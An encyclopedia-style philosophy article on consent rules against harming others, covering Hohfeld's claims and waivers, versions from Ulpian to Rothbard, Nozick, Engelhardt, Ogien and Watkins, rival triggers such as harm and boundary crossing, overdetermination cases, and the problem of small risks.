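# Consent-based rules against harming others among agents with different values

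## The rule and its parts

A consent rule is a moral rule that forbids doing a certain kind of thing to another agent unless that agent validly consents. Roman jurists had a similar maxim. Modern philosophers have built political theories on versions of the rule, and some propose it as the minimum rule that agents with no shared values could live by.

A tattoo is a simple case. The tattooist drives a needle through someone's skin over and over, draws blood and leaves a mark for life. If she does this to a passenger asleep on a train, she commits an assault, and a nasty one. If she does it to a customer who picked the design and sat down in her chair, she performs a service and earns her fee. The needle and the ink are the same. The difference is that the customer agreed. In general form:

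> A may not do X to B unless B validly consents.

Valid consent here means consent that succeeds in making permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the consenter. (A yes that the tattooist obtains with a lie about the ink is still a yes, but it may not be a valid one.)

To apply the rule, one has to say who A and B are. In most versions A is any individual, and in some A can also be a group, bound on the same terms. The economist Murray Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, held governments to the same rule as private persons and concluded that taxation is a form of aggression. Trevor Watkins (2024), in *Render no harm without consent, except in self-defense*, counts every human as B, with no exceptions for wealth, age, gender or position.

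The trigger is the feature of an act that makes consent necessary, so the choice of trigger greatly affects which acts need consent. Suppose a barber gives a sleeping passenger a neat, flattering haircut. If the trigger is harm, it is unclear whether he needed permission, since philosophers disagree about what harm is. He plainly needed it if the trigger is a boundary crossing, meaning an intrusion on an agent's body, property or other protected sphere, whether or not it leaves the agent worse off. If the trigger is any effect at all, he needed permission even for the noise of his scissors if it would wake the passenger.

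The consent exception covers only acts within the scope of the consent, which is the set of acts it permits. A boxer who agrees to a fight permits his opponent to punch him, but not to hit him with an iron bar. Writers also disagree about whether some acts lie beyond anyone's power to permit. Locke held that a person cannot make it permissible for someone else to kill him, because he has no right to kill himself. Robert Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a person may permit another to do anything to him, unless he has acquired an obligation to a third party not to allow it. An actor who has promised a film studio to keep his arms bare until shooting ends can still consent to a tattoo on his arm. The tattooist then does the actor no wrong, but the actor has wronged the studio.

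Some versions add a further exception, usually self-defence, so that the full form becomes "unless B validly consents or some listed exception applies".

### Claims, duties, powers and waivers

Philosophers usually describe what consent does in a vocabulary that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld worked out in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1913). Hohfeld thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations and reasoned badly as a result. He reserved "right" for the relation that always comes with someone else's duty, and he suggested "claim" as the best synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the general definition that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, for example, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and these are two descriptions of one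 relation. Because Y owes the duty to X in particular, X can release Y from it.

A privilege is the absence of a duty. X has a privilege of walking on his own land because he has no duty to stay off it. Claims and privileges together settle what each person may, must and must not do, and a power is the ability to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ordering, promising, selling and consenting among the ways people use powers. Waiver, the power relevant to a consent rule, lets a right-holder release another agent from a duty owed to the right-holder. A neighbour who invites you into his house waives his claim that you keep out, and you gain a privilege of entering. Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunities, which a person has when somebody else lacks the power to change her claims and duties.

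In these terms, the tattoo customer starts with a claim against everybody that they not pierce his skin, and everybody, including the tattooist, has a matching duty to him. He has the power to waive that claim. He also has an immunity, so neither his friends nor a majority of the people in the shop can waive the claim for him. When he agrees to the tattoo, he uses his power. The tattooist's duty to him lapses for this design on this arm, and she gains the privilege of doing what would have been an assault without his consent. The man in the next chair still has his duty to the customer.

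The tattooist's privilege does not give her a claim that the customer let her finish. Hohfeld illustrates this with a shrimp salad whose owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X violates nobody's claim if he eats the salad, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that X gets nothing violates no claim of X's. Similarly, the customer has permitted the tattoo but has not promised to sit still for it. Promising is a different power, one that gives the other party a new claim. If he gets up after the outline, the tattooist has no claim that he stay unless he also promised to. Getting up and telling her to stop is revocation, the withdrawal of consent, which restores the duty that the consent had lifted.

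Self-defence also ends a duty, but without consent. In Hohfeld's example, X puts Y in fear of bodily harm, and Y immediately loses the duty not to use force against X, up to the force needed to repel the attack. The attack itself ends the duty, although X has agreed to nothing and exercised no power.

Hohfeld called the facts that change such relations "operative" facts, and he counted absences among them. For a contract, he listed the age of the parties, an offer and an acceptance, but also that the person making the offer had not wilfully misrepresented anything important or revoked the offer. We can analyse valid consent in much the same way. It requires a yes from someone able to give it, and the absence of fraud and revocation. The signed form in the tattooist's drawer belongs with what Hohfeld called "evidential" facts. The customer consented when he signed it and handed it over, and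 from then on the paper is only evidence that he did. When Watkins recommends that people give consent before witnesses, he is, on Hohfeld's distinction, asking only for better evidence of the consent.

### The main versions

The oldest version is *volenti non fit injuria*, usually translated "to a willing person, injury is not done". It goes back to the Roman jurist Ulpian and is still a defence against a suit for damages in English law. It supplies only the consent exception, and the rest of the law determines what counts as an injury.

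John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), limits what society may compel through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. The other versions govern what individuals may do to each other, and only some of them also draw conclusions about the state. Mill's formula mentions the will of the person society wants to restrain, but not whether the people he might harm have consented to the harm.

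Rothbard called his non-aggression principle the fundamental axiom of libertarian theory. The reference article *Nonaggression Axiom* on libertarianism.org presents it alongside the novelist Ayn Rand's version, "no man may initiate the use of physical force against others". Neither version mentions consent. Watkins reads the principle literally, as forbidding surgery and contact sports, and his own "HarmConsent rule" mentions consent explicitly. But one can also read "aggress" as excluding acts that the other person consents to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a boxer who agrees to a match as waiving his right not to be punched on the nose, and on that reading his opponent's punches are not aggression.

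Nozick pictures a line around each individual in "moral space". In Locke's theory, natural rights fix where the line runs, but other theories may draw it elsewhere. Nozick asks why a society should not prohibit every crossing to which the person inside has not first consented. This prohibition is the consent rule stated in terms of boundaries. He contrasts it with a system that lets anyone cross if they fully compensate the person inside, leaving her no worse off than if they had not crossed.

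The last two versions come from philosophers who worked on ethics rather than on the state. H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr., an American bioethicist, proposed a principle of permission, which Carrera (2011) describes as letting people and communities coexist when their moralities differ in content. The French philosopher Ruwen Ogien developed his minimal ethics in the late 2000s. *What is Minimal Ethics?*, an ethique.xyz page by advocates of the theory, lists its three principles: do no harm to others, consider everyone equally, and treat what people do to themselves as irrelevant to ethics.

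| Version | Formula | Binds | Trigger | Exceptions in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Volenti non fit injuria* | "Nulla iniuria est, quae in volentem fiat" (Ulpian) | Anyone otherwise liable | Injury, as the law defines it | Consent |
| Mill's harm principle | Power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others" | Society | Compulsion of an individual | Preventing harm to others |
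| Rothbard's non-aggression principle | "no one may threaten or commit violence ('aggress') against another man's person or property" | Individuals and states | Violence or the threat of it | Defence against the aggressor |
| Boundary crossings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* | "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings" | Individuals and groups | Boundary crossing | Consent |
| Engelhardt's principle of permission | In paraphrase: do not act on others without their permission | Everyone, including people with no shared morality | Acting on another person | Permission |
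| Ogien's minimal ethics, from ethique.xyz | "Don't do harm to others" | Everyone | Deliberate, direct and unjust harm | None |
| Watkins's HarmConsent rule | "Render no harm without consent, except in self-defense" | All humans, and governments | Material damage to an individual | Consent, self-defence |

Ogien's and Watkins's triggers are similar but different. Ogien's principle concerns unjust harm, so someone has to decide which harms are unjust before applying it. Watkins counts any material damage as harm, including a surgeon's incision, which the patient's consent makes permissible.

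### Three senses of "minimal"

Ogien's word "minimal" would suit most of these rules, but it has at least three meanings, and a rule may be minimal in one sense and not in another.

A morality is minimal in number if it has few principles. Watkins wants exactly one. He reasons that if two different principles on the same subject were both correct, one would have to be more correct than the other, or they would be the same principle. He concludes that a correct moral principle must have a single expression, and he compares the search for it to physicists' search for a fundamental particle. Rothbard similarly thinks one can deduce the whole of libertarian theory from his axiom.

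A morality is minimal in content if it contains no theory of the good life. Ogien's morality has three principles, more than Watkins's has, but it is minimal in content because it sets out no view of how anyone should live. The website ethique.xyz presents it as an answer to moralists who see morality everywhere and want to dictate how people live.

Finally, a morality is minimal in demand if it imposes few duties beyond leaving others alone. It recognises mostly negative claims, which are claims to non-interference, and few positive claims to goods or services. Everybody can respect everybody else's negative claims at once, just by refraining, whereas positive claims may add up to more than the available resources. (This concerns each agent's duties, not their enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that courts and police may cost more than a welfare system.) The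 philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that where there are no hospitals and no health service, everyone still has a duty not to assault a sick stranger, but it is hard to say who in particular has a duty to treat him, or what treatment he could demand. A rule that is minimal in demand can therefore work between agents who share no institutions.

The rule's minimal content is probably its main attraction for people who expect disagreement about values to last. A tattooist needs to know whether her customer agreed to have a snake on his neck. She does not need to know why he wants it, and she can think it a terrible idea. A duty to benefit him would require her to have some view of what is good for him, and the two of them may disagree about that.

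In *Engelhardt on the Common Morality in Bioethics*, Iltis (2018) describes a practical case. In the 1970s, an American national commission looked for principles of human research that people of any conviction could accept, and settled on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Engelhardt wrote a paper for the commission in support of general principles, but later counted it among the sins of his youth. He came to think that such principles settle disputes only among people who already more or less agree. For example, a follower of John Rawls and a follower of Nozick can both favour justice and still reach opposite verdicts on a health system that lets the rich buy better care even if this leaves the poor worse off. Engelhardt called people divided in this way "moral strangers". In Carrera's account, he left beneficence and justice to particular communities and kept permission as the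 principle that holds between them.

Engelhardt's moral strangers are people. Diverse agents are a wider category, whose members differ in what they value and possibly also in power, kind of mind, or what can hurt them. The more two agents differ, the worse each is likely to be at guessing what is good for the other, and the more there is to gain from a rule that lets the affected agent decide for itself.

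Someone can accept such a rule without thinking that it is the whole of morality. In *Invariances* (2001), Nozick divided ethics into several layers, the first of which is an "ethics of respect" made up of negative rights. He held that this is the only layer that a society may compel its members to observe.

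## What counts as affecting or harming someone

A consent rule gives the affected agent a say only over acts that fall under its trigger. The main candidates are any effect at all, harm, boundary crossing, and interference with the other agent's plans. These six cases separate them:

- The nap. A enters B's empty house without permission, sleeps in B's bed and leaves. Nobody ever finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects.
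- The rival shop. A opens a bakery opposite B's and sells better bread. B goes out of business.
- The gas bill. A stranger quietly pays B's overdue gas bill.
- The insult. A tells B that his novel is worthless.
- The drowning. B is drowning in a pond. A could easily pull him out, but walks on.
- The two shooters. X and Y, acting independently, shoot Z at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him.

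### Defining the triggers

An act affects B if it causes any change in B or in B's circumstances, whether good, bad or neutral. This is the widest trigger, and applying it requires no view about what is good for B.

Harm is narrower, and philosophers define it in several ways. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, started from the idea of a setback to interests in *Harm to Others* (1984). A person's interests, in his sense, include staying alive, keeping healthy and having at least a minimal income, as well as larger aims such as writing good novels or raising a family. But Feinberg thought that a setback was not enough for the harm principle. It must also be a wrong, meaning that it violates the person's rights:

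> A harms B if and only if A sets back B's interests and in doing so violates B's rights.

In Feinberg's sense, a setback to someone's interests is a harm only if it violates their rights. Someone who validly consents to a setback waives the right it would have violated, so the setback does not harm them. For example, a boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in a fair match has not harmed him. The rule "do not harm B unless B consents" therefore amounts to "do not harm B", because the definition of harm already excludes setbacks to which B validly consents.

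A popular alternative leaves rights out. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state it, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. If W stands for B's welfare over her whole life, the harm that an act does her is

> W(without the act) − W(with the act)

and the act harms her if this number is above zero. The account measures overall harm, so a vaccination that hurts for a second and prevents a month of illness does no harm.

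The baseline here is what the situation would have been without the act. Using the situation before the act instead would miss the harm in an example from the legal philosopher James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*. A doctor maliciously gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs her fever. The patient is no worse off than just before she took the drug, when she already had a fever, but she is worse off than she would have been without it.

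Boundary crossing requires no such comparison. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), a North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man went onto another's unenclosed land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass. The damage may affect how much the trespasser pays, but not whether he trespassed.

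A crossing may matter even if it does no damage. The philosopher Warren Quinn, quoted in Burri (2016), *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, thought that people should have the main say over what others do to their bodies and minds because these are parts of them. He thought that denying them that say would be a grave indignity, even if it promoted human welfare overall.

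The last trigger concerns plans. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, developed it as one of three principles for AI systems, but they derive it from the reasoning of agents in general. An action plan, in their terms, is an action together with the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. An agent should not adopt a plan if it is rationally bound to believe that the plan is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other gives informed consent. Suppose agent a plans to do A₁ for reasons C₁, and agent b plans to do A₂ for reasons C₂. The plans are consistent when

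> ◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂)

P means that something is physically possible, ◇ₐ that *a* can rationally believe it, and □ₐ that rationality requires *a* to believe it. In words, either *a* can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or *a* can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could not apply together.

In one of their examples, a man steps into the road to catch a bus, and a bystander sees an oncoming car and drags him back. The man cannot both cross and not cross, so the two actions conflict. But he planned to cross only if no cars were coming, and the bystander pulled him back only because one was. The reasons cannot apply together, so the bystander has not violated his autonomy, although she used force on him. (She has certainly crossed a boundary, so under that trigger she needs either his consent or some exception.)

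Kim and colleagues then add a principle of joint autonomy for acts that are certain to upset someone's plans, but not any particular person's. Their example is someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. Suppose the crowd has ten people and the bomb will kill exactly one. The bomber can rationally believe of each person individually that she will get home for dinner, but he cannot rationally believe that all ten will. Under joint autonomy, a plan violates autonomy if it is inconsistent with a set of other agents' plans that are consistent with each other. The ten people's plans to get home for dinner are consistent with each other but not with the bomber's plan, so he has violated their joint autonomy.

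### Running the cases

In the table, "yes" means that the agent who acts needs the other's consent.

| Case | Any effect | Wrongful setback to interests | Lower welfare than without the act | Boundary crossing | Conflict with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nap | Only if indiscernible effects count | Yes | No | Yes | Only if B plans to keep strangers out |
| The rival shop | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on how one describes B's plan |
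| The gas bill | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the payment upsets a plan of B's |
| The insult | Yes | No | Yes, if it lowers B's welfare at all | No | Usually no |
| The drowning | Only if omissions have effects | Only if B has a right to rescue | Yes, if the failure itself counts as the act | No | Yes, if B is sure to drown otherwise |
| The two shooters | Yes | Yes, compared with what Z had a right to | No, for either shot | Yes | Yes |

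The nap is a difficult case for a rule that requires consent only for harmful acts. B is no worse off than without the nap, so on the counterfactual comparison A needed no permission. Edwards accepts that A still wronged B. The example comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who argued in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that liberals should replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", which he based on Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Feinberg's definition handles the case better, because a trespass can set back the owner's interests, in Feinberg's sense, even if the owner never notices it.

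Edwards thinks that one version of the harm principle can handle the nap example. If a country bans only harmful trespass, more people will attempt harmless trespass than if it bans all trespass, and some will get it wrong, for instance because the owner they thought was on holiday is at home. So a ban on harmless trespass can prevent harm. This is a good answer for a legislature, which has to make general laws. But a consent rule triggered by harm applies only if A's own act harmed B, and here it did not. Edwards also suggests that the trespasser may create a tiny risk for no good reason, which raises the general problem of small risks.

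Another solution is to count any violation of B's rights as making B worse off. The nap then becomes a harm, but only because B already had a right to keep A out. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, objects that a harm principle becomes "vacuous" if its defenders adjust the meaning of harm to fit whatever they already want to prohibit. A consent rule would have the same problem, because what it called harm would in practice be boundary crossing.

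The rival shop raises the opposite difficulty. B would have kept his living if A had stayed away. If the rule requires consent for anything that lowers someone's welfare, A needed B's permission to open a bakery, and B had good reason to refuse. A shoplifter who takes one loaf costs B far less than A does, yet almost everyone thinks that the shoplifter wrongs him and A does not. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, treats it as a commonplace of private law that someone who lures away your customers harms you without wronging you, whereas someone who cuts across your lawn wrongs you even if the harm is negligible. He concludes that people's legal rights against each other are rights against injuries that others bring about in certain ways, not against harm as such.

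Suppose A burns down B's bakery, and B ends up exactly as poor as he would have if A had taken his customers by competing with him. B's loss is the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain why competition is permitted and arson is not. The cases differ because B owned the bakery but not his customers. A rule against harm therefore needs an exception for competition, and the natural reason for that exception is that B has no claim to his customers' trade, which welfare alone cannot establish.

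Appealing to people's plans does not settle what counts as affecting or harming someone either. If the street can support only one bakery, A's plan to win the customers and B's plan to keep them interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues hold that interfering with an unethical plan violates nobody's autonomy, and they count a plan as unethical if, among other things, it interferes with a plan that passes their other tests. This seems to make each baker's plan unethical because of the other, and leaves open who should give way. (They refer to a book by Hooker for this and other complications.) One can avoid the conflict by describing B's plan as selling bread to whoever prefers his. B's reasons for acting then no longer apply when the customers prefer A's bread, so A has not interfered with his plan. Whether A needs B's consent therefore depends on how B's plan is described, even though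 A does the same thing in either case.

If any effect on B triggers the consent rule, the stranger who pays the gas bill needs B's consent. Under the other triggers he usually does not, though he may if B was withholding payment in a dispute with the gas company, because paying the bill wrecks B's plan. Unrequested benefits can also involve the body, as when a surgeon sedates a patient who has refused an operation, operates anyway and cures her. If her life goes better as a result, the surgeon has done her no overall harm, so on the counterfactual trigger he never needed her consent. This is a serious defect, since a consent rule is supposed to let the affected agent decide for herself. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists a related objection, that the account makes it hard to explain how anyone could harm a person while benefiting her. One could reply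 by counting each bad effect separately, so that the incision is a harm even if the operation is a benefit. But then a dentist who hurts a patient for a second has also harmed him, and the trigger starts to cover almost everything that anyone dislikes.

Whether an insult harms someone depends on what counts as harm. If B's welfare includes his mood, A's remark about the novel harms him for as long as he minds it. Feinberg did not count mere distress, offence or irritation as a setback to interests. Edwards describes a stricter view, on which an act harms someone only if it reduces his prospects in life, by taking away valuable opportunities or his ability to use them. On that view, an insult is usually harmless, but offensive jokes that drive someone out of his workplace do harm him. Under the boundary trigger, even if A is cruel to B, she needs no consent as long as she doesn't touch him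 or use anything of his.

In the drowning case, the counterfactual test gives different answers depending on which event one removes. If A had not taken a walk, B would have drowned anyway, so the walk did not harm him. If A had rescued B, B would have lived, so the failure to rescue him harmed him a great deal. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him. On this view, A harms B by walking on if B was due a rescue, so one has to know what B was due before judging whether A harmed him.

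The test for conflicts between plans, read literally, covers A's walk as well. A cannot walk on and also rationally believe that B will be at work tomorrow, if nobody else is there to save him. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, discusses a theory by the philosopher Michael Smith that keeps two duties apart, one not to interfere with the exercise of others' rational capacities and one to help them have such capacities. Davis argues that the duty not to interfere always binds, while the duty to help binds only sometimes. A consent rule that treated failing to help as interference would lose this difference, and it would no longer be minimal in demand. (Whether a duty to rescue should stand beside the rule is a separate matter.)

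### Why "any effect" cannot be the trigger

If A needs B's consent for anything that affects him, she needs it to open her bakery, to close it, and to tell him what she thinks of his novel. Knocking on his door to ask for consent also affects him, so she would already need his consent to knock, and she could never permissibly ask for it.

If omissions can affect people, A can break the rule even by doing nothing. Suppose opening the bakery would affect B, and not opening it would affect the miller who hoped to supply it with flour. If both refuse consent, the rule forbids A both to open the bakery and to leave it closed. If omissions don't count, A can comply by doing nothing, but only an agent who never does anything can be sure of keeping the rule.

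*Report to the Treasurer of Injustice* (Dolan, 2021) satirizes the idea that everyone affected by an act must consent to it, including future generations. In the future society it describes, this rule means that every act wrongs everyone, and the state issues a currency backed by the resulting injustices. Some citizens retreat into lifelong solitary confinement to avoid wronging anybody, but officials find that this harms the economy.

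Nobody can live by a rule that requires consent for every effect on another person, so anyone who starts from this rule has to narrow it. Counting only bad effects turns it into a version of a rule against harm, and counting only effects on a person's body and property brings it close to a rule against boundary crossing. Another option is to exclude effects that are too small to matter, which requires a way to decide which effects are that small.

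### The two shooters

Suppose Z would have had 50 more units of welfare if he had lived, and has none if he dies.

| What happens | Z's remaining welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither shoots | 50 |
| Only X shoots | 0 |
| Only Y shoots | 0 |
| Both shoot | 0 |

Both shoot, so the actual figure is 0. Without X's shot, Y's would still have killed Z, so the figure would still be 0, and the harm X did is 0 − 0 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for Y. Neither harmed Z on the counterfactual account, so under a consent rule with this trigger neither needed Z's consent. If X had come alone, his shot would have done 50 units of harm. Each man escapes the rule because the other also shot, and two murderers who understood the rule could arrange this on purpose.

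Philosophers call this overdetermination, because Z's death has two causes and either would have been enough. In the closely related cases of pre-emption, one cause acts first and prevents another from taking effect. Carlson and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which Bobby Knight, enraged at a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. Had Knight not been learning anger management, he would have dismembered Phil. Choking therefore leaves Phil better off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account it does him no harm. If a consent rule used this account, an agent with a worse temper could do more to people without asking.

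The most influential repair builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Neil Feit developed: several events can harm a person together even if none of them harms him by itself. Carlson and colleagues give a simple version. A group of events harms a person if and only if

1. he would have been better off if none of them had occurred, and
2. no smaller group within it already meets the first condition.

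If neither man had shot, Z would have had 50 instead of 0, so the two shots together meet the first condition. Neither shot meets it alone, so the pair also meets the second condition, and together the shots harm Z. The second condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, the two shots and a blackbird's song would together count as harming Z too, since he would have lived if none of the three had occurred.

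The problem is that the repair assigns harm to the pair of shots, whereas a consent rule has to specify what X and Y may each not do. A rule against contributing to a harmful group of acts without consent would apply to each agent, but a case from Carlson and colleagues shows that it would also forbid acts that do no harm. X shoots Z dead, and then Y fires into the corpse. If X had held back, Y would have killed Z. Z would have lived if neither had fired, but not if only one of them had held back, so the pair of shots meets both conditions. Y's act therefore belongs to a group that harmed Z, although Z was already dead when Y fired. Y is a would-be murderer and may have wronged Z in some other way, but his shot did not affect Z's welfare.

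The simple version also fails in a case where two people inject a man with different substances, each harmless alone but deadly when mixed. He would have lived if either injection had been left out, so each one harms him. Because each injection counts as harming him, the pair breaks the second condition, and the account implies that the two injections do not harm him together. This is a strange result for a theory of harm, but it matters less for a consent rule, because each injector needed consent anyway.

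Feit prefers a broader version, on which two groups of events that harm a person to the same degree also harm him when taken together. Carlson and colleagues object with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a headache. His welfare would be 20 with no pills and 50 with one, but it is 45 with two, because two pills give him heartburn. Each pill does him 5 units of harm, since he would have had 50 without it. On Feit's version, the two pills therefore harm him together. But they also benefit him together, since he would have had only 20 without them. Both verdicts are meant to be about overall harm and benefit, so they contradict each other.

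Carlson and colleagues conclude that to harm someone is to affect her welfare negatively, and that counterfactual comparisons cannot fully capture this. A causal account, which *What it means for an event to harm* describes as a popular alternative, seems to fit. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. This requires a theory of causation that can handle the case of two bullets, and Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories of causation fail in at least one of a set of cases that includes overdetermination and pre-emption. Immerman still defends a version of the counterfactual account of harm in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. The dispute continues, and *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that philosophers have overlooked the true significance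 of pre-emption and overdetermination cases.

A consent rule can avoid the dispute by using another trigger. X's bullet enters Z's body whatever Y does, so X crosses a boundary, and the same is true of Y. The plan trigger also works, because X cannot shoot Z dead and rationally believe that Z will keep his appointments next week. A defender of harm could instead change the baseline to what Z has a right to. Z had a right that neither man shoot him, so the baseline is 50, and each shot counts as harm. Edwards illustrates this kind of baseline with a doctor who prolongs a patient's fever and a second doctor who would otherwise have poisoned her. Both acts violate the patient's rights, so whichever doctor acts has harmed her. This works, but the answer now depends on which rights Z has.

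### Which triggers need a theory of welfare or of rights

To apply the counterfactual trigger and reach a figure like the 50 units in the example, A needs a theory of welfare, which is an account of what makes B's life go better or worse. The theory might be based on pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else. A also needs a theory of rights for the trigger to let the rival baker open her shop. Feinberg's definition explicitly requires both theories, since it counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also violates their rights.

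Under the plan trigger, A has to know more than what B intends to do. Kim and colleagues protect only ethical plans, and one of their tests for an ethical plan is whether the agent can rationally believe that it maximises total expected utility. A therefore needs a theory of welfare to tell which of B's plans she has to respect. If two acceptable plans compete for the same customers or the same parking space, there also has to be a way to decide who goes first, which a theory of rights would provide.

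Using boundary crossing as the test requires a theory of rights but not a theory of welfare. A can know that she may not sleep in B's house without knowing whether a nap would harm B, or what would count as harming B. That makes boundary crossing the best trigger for a rule with minimal content. But it leaves the baker, the novelist and the drowning man without protection, and it is useless until the parties agree where the boundaries are. Skin is a fairly clear boundary for human beings. Others are less visible. For example, the summary of Ripstein's *Private Wrongs* includes a mistaken news report that ruins someone's reputation among the wrongs he explains by the idea that each person is in charge of his or her own person and property. Agreeing on who owns the land, and why, is harder still.

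Welfare may still matter when people draw the boundaries. Edwards argues that a ban on all uninvited entry may prevent harm overall, because intruders are bad at judging which entries are harmless. People could accept the ban for that reason and then apply it to the nap without measuring anyone's welfare. They would have to argue about what is good for people when they drew the boundary, but not each time someone wanted to cross it.

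## Trivial effects and small risks

A woman lights her stove on a cold evening. Some of the smoke drifts into her neighbours' lungs, and there is a tiny chance that a spark will set fire to somebody's roof. Nearly everyone thinks she may do this without asking. But if a consent rule forbids boundary crossings, there is a simple argument that she may not:

1. It is wrong to cross a person's boundary, or to risk crossing it, without that person's consent, however small the crossing or the risk.
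2. The fire sends smoke and light across many people's boundaries and puts them at a small risk of worse.
3. She cannot get the consent of all of them.
4. Therefore, it is wrong for her to light the fire.

This is the paralysis objection, and it applies equally to driving, mowing the lawn and flying a plane. A rule against "any effect" on others forbids nearly everything. According to the objection, restricting the rule to effects on body and property doesn't help much, because ordinary life is full of small intrusions on both.

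Premise 3 is hard to deny. As McCarthy (1997) points out in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, people often don't know who will bear the risks they impose, and often impose very small risks on a great many people. So most replies are objections to premise 1 or premise 2.

### Itches and flashlights

People who hold Lockean theories of natural rights usually favor a government that leaves people alone. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1985) argued that applying these theories seriously to pollution would require restricting much of the freedom that Lockeans want to protect. He also thought the theories may be too lax about unwanted risks that never end in damage.

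In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, David Sobel (2012) directs the objection at the view that our most basic rights come from owning ourselves. He imagines a pollutant that people release when they drive, fly, mow the lawn or make toasters. Its only effect is to make you itch once a year. The itch is worse the more of the pollutant lands on you, but it is never more than annoying. On this view, you own your skin, so anyone who puts the pollutant there without your permission infringes your rights. If the strength of the right doesn't depend on the size of the harm, causing the itch takes as much good to justify as taking your spare kidney. People would have to stop much of the world's industry and transport, and perhaps put out most fires.

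Sobel's companion paper, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, traces the trouble to two commitments. "No Lower Limit" means that no harmful crossing is too small to infringe a right. Nozick noted that in the natural rights tradition even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and he found it hard to imagine a principled way to exempt small risks while counting small certain harms. "All Infringements are Equal" means that every infringement takes the same amount of good to justify. Together they forbid flying a plane over someone if there is a one in a trillion chance that it will crash on her. They even forbid throwing a stick for a dog, since it might hit somebody whom the thrower hasn't seen. (Nozick's own way out was to allow crossings in exchange for compensation, which replaces consent with something else.)

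The economist David Friedman used light instead of smoke in an example described in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, an essay on libertarianism.org. If I fire a thousand-megawatt laser at your house, I have plainly invaded your property. If your right to control your land is absolute, the intensity makes no difference, and you may also forbid a beam no brighter than a flashlight. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* quotes Friedman's phrase "trespass by single photons" and raises the worry that people would then violate others' rights by turning on the lights at home.

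Rothbard accepted much of this for smoke. He wanted to stop anyone from putting pollutants into the air, and he compared the complaint about cost to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive. But he made an exception for radio waves, arguing that they are invisible and harmless and so don't interfere with an owner's use or enjoyment of his property. *Libertarianism and Pollution* replies that this exception doesn't cover noise, smoke or visible light, which people do notice. It adds that Rothbard thought value is subjective, so he has little basis for overruling an owner who says that the radio waves frighten him. Lester, in *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, accepts that low-level radiation is an imposition on people who haven't consented to it, though a trivial one.

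Friedman (1995) concluded that libertarian principles, at least as they stand, cannot determine what property rights include, and he could not see how even to start working that out from them. So he asked which legal rules would make people happiest, although he rejected utilitarianism as a moral theory. This gives him a way to decide about flashlights, but a rule that depends on what makes people happy is no longer minimal in content.

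### A threshold

The obvious reply to premise 1 is that some crossings are too small to count. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who combine self-ownership with an egalitarian view of natural resources, give an example that Sobel quotes. While putting out a dangerous fire, you accidentally send a chip of stone a hundred yards, and it lightly flicks someone's hand. On a strict reading of self-ownership, you have violated her rights. They think most people with libertarian leanings will want to reject this conclusion, and they say their view can allow exceptions, including one for very unlikely crossings and one for crossings that do only trivial harm.

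A threshold adds only a number to the rule if it is a probability, but the rule then treats a one in a million chance of a scratch like a one in a million chance of death. Nozick considered a better version, with a single cutoff for expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. This version requires a measure of how bad each harm is, and therefore a theory of welfare, which a rule based only on boundary crossing does not require.

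Sobel has several other objections to a threshold. A risk just below it infringes nobody's rights, while one just above it is a full infringement, so a minute difference in risk matters more than all the risk below the threshold. Strangers could play Russian roulette with your head if the gun had enough chambers, and a state could hold a lottery for people's organs if each person's chance of losing were low enough. (One could reply that the surgeon who operates on the losers is certain to cross a boundary, whatever the odds were in the draw.) The reason for running a risk also makes no difference under a threshold, so an act that endangers others for no benefit is permitted on the same terms as a trip to the hospital.

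Perhaps the most damaging objection is that small risks add up. Suppose that the rule requires consent only for risks of death above 1 in a million, and that a car trip puts a risk of 1 in 10 million on each bystander. A driver then doesn't need consent for a single trip. But if eleven people each make such a trip past the same bystanders, the total risk to each bystander is above 1 in a million, even though none of the drivers needed consent.

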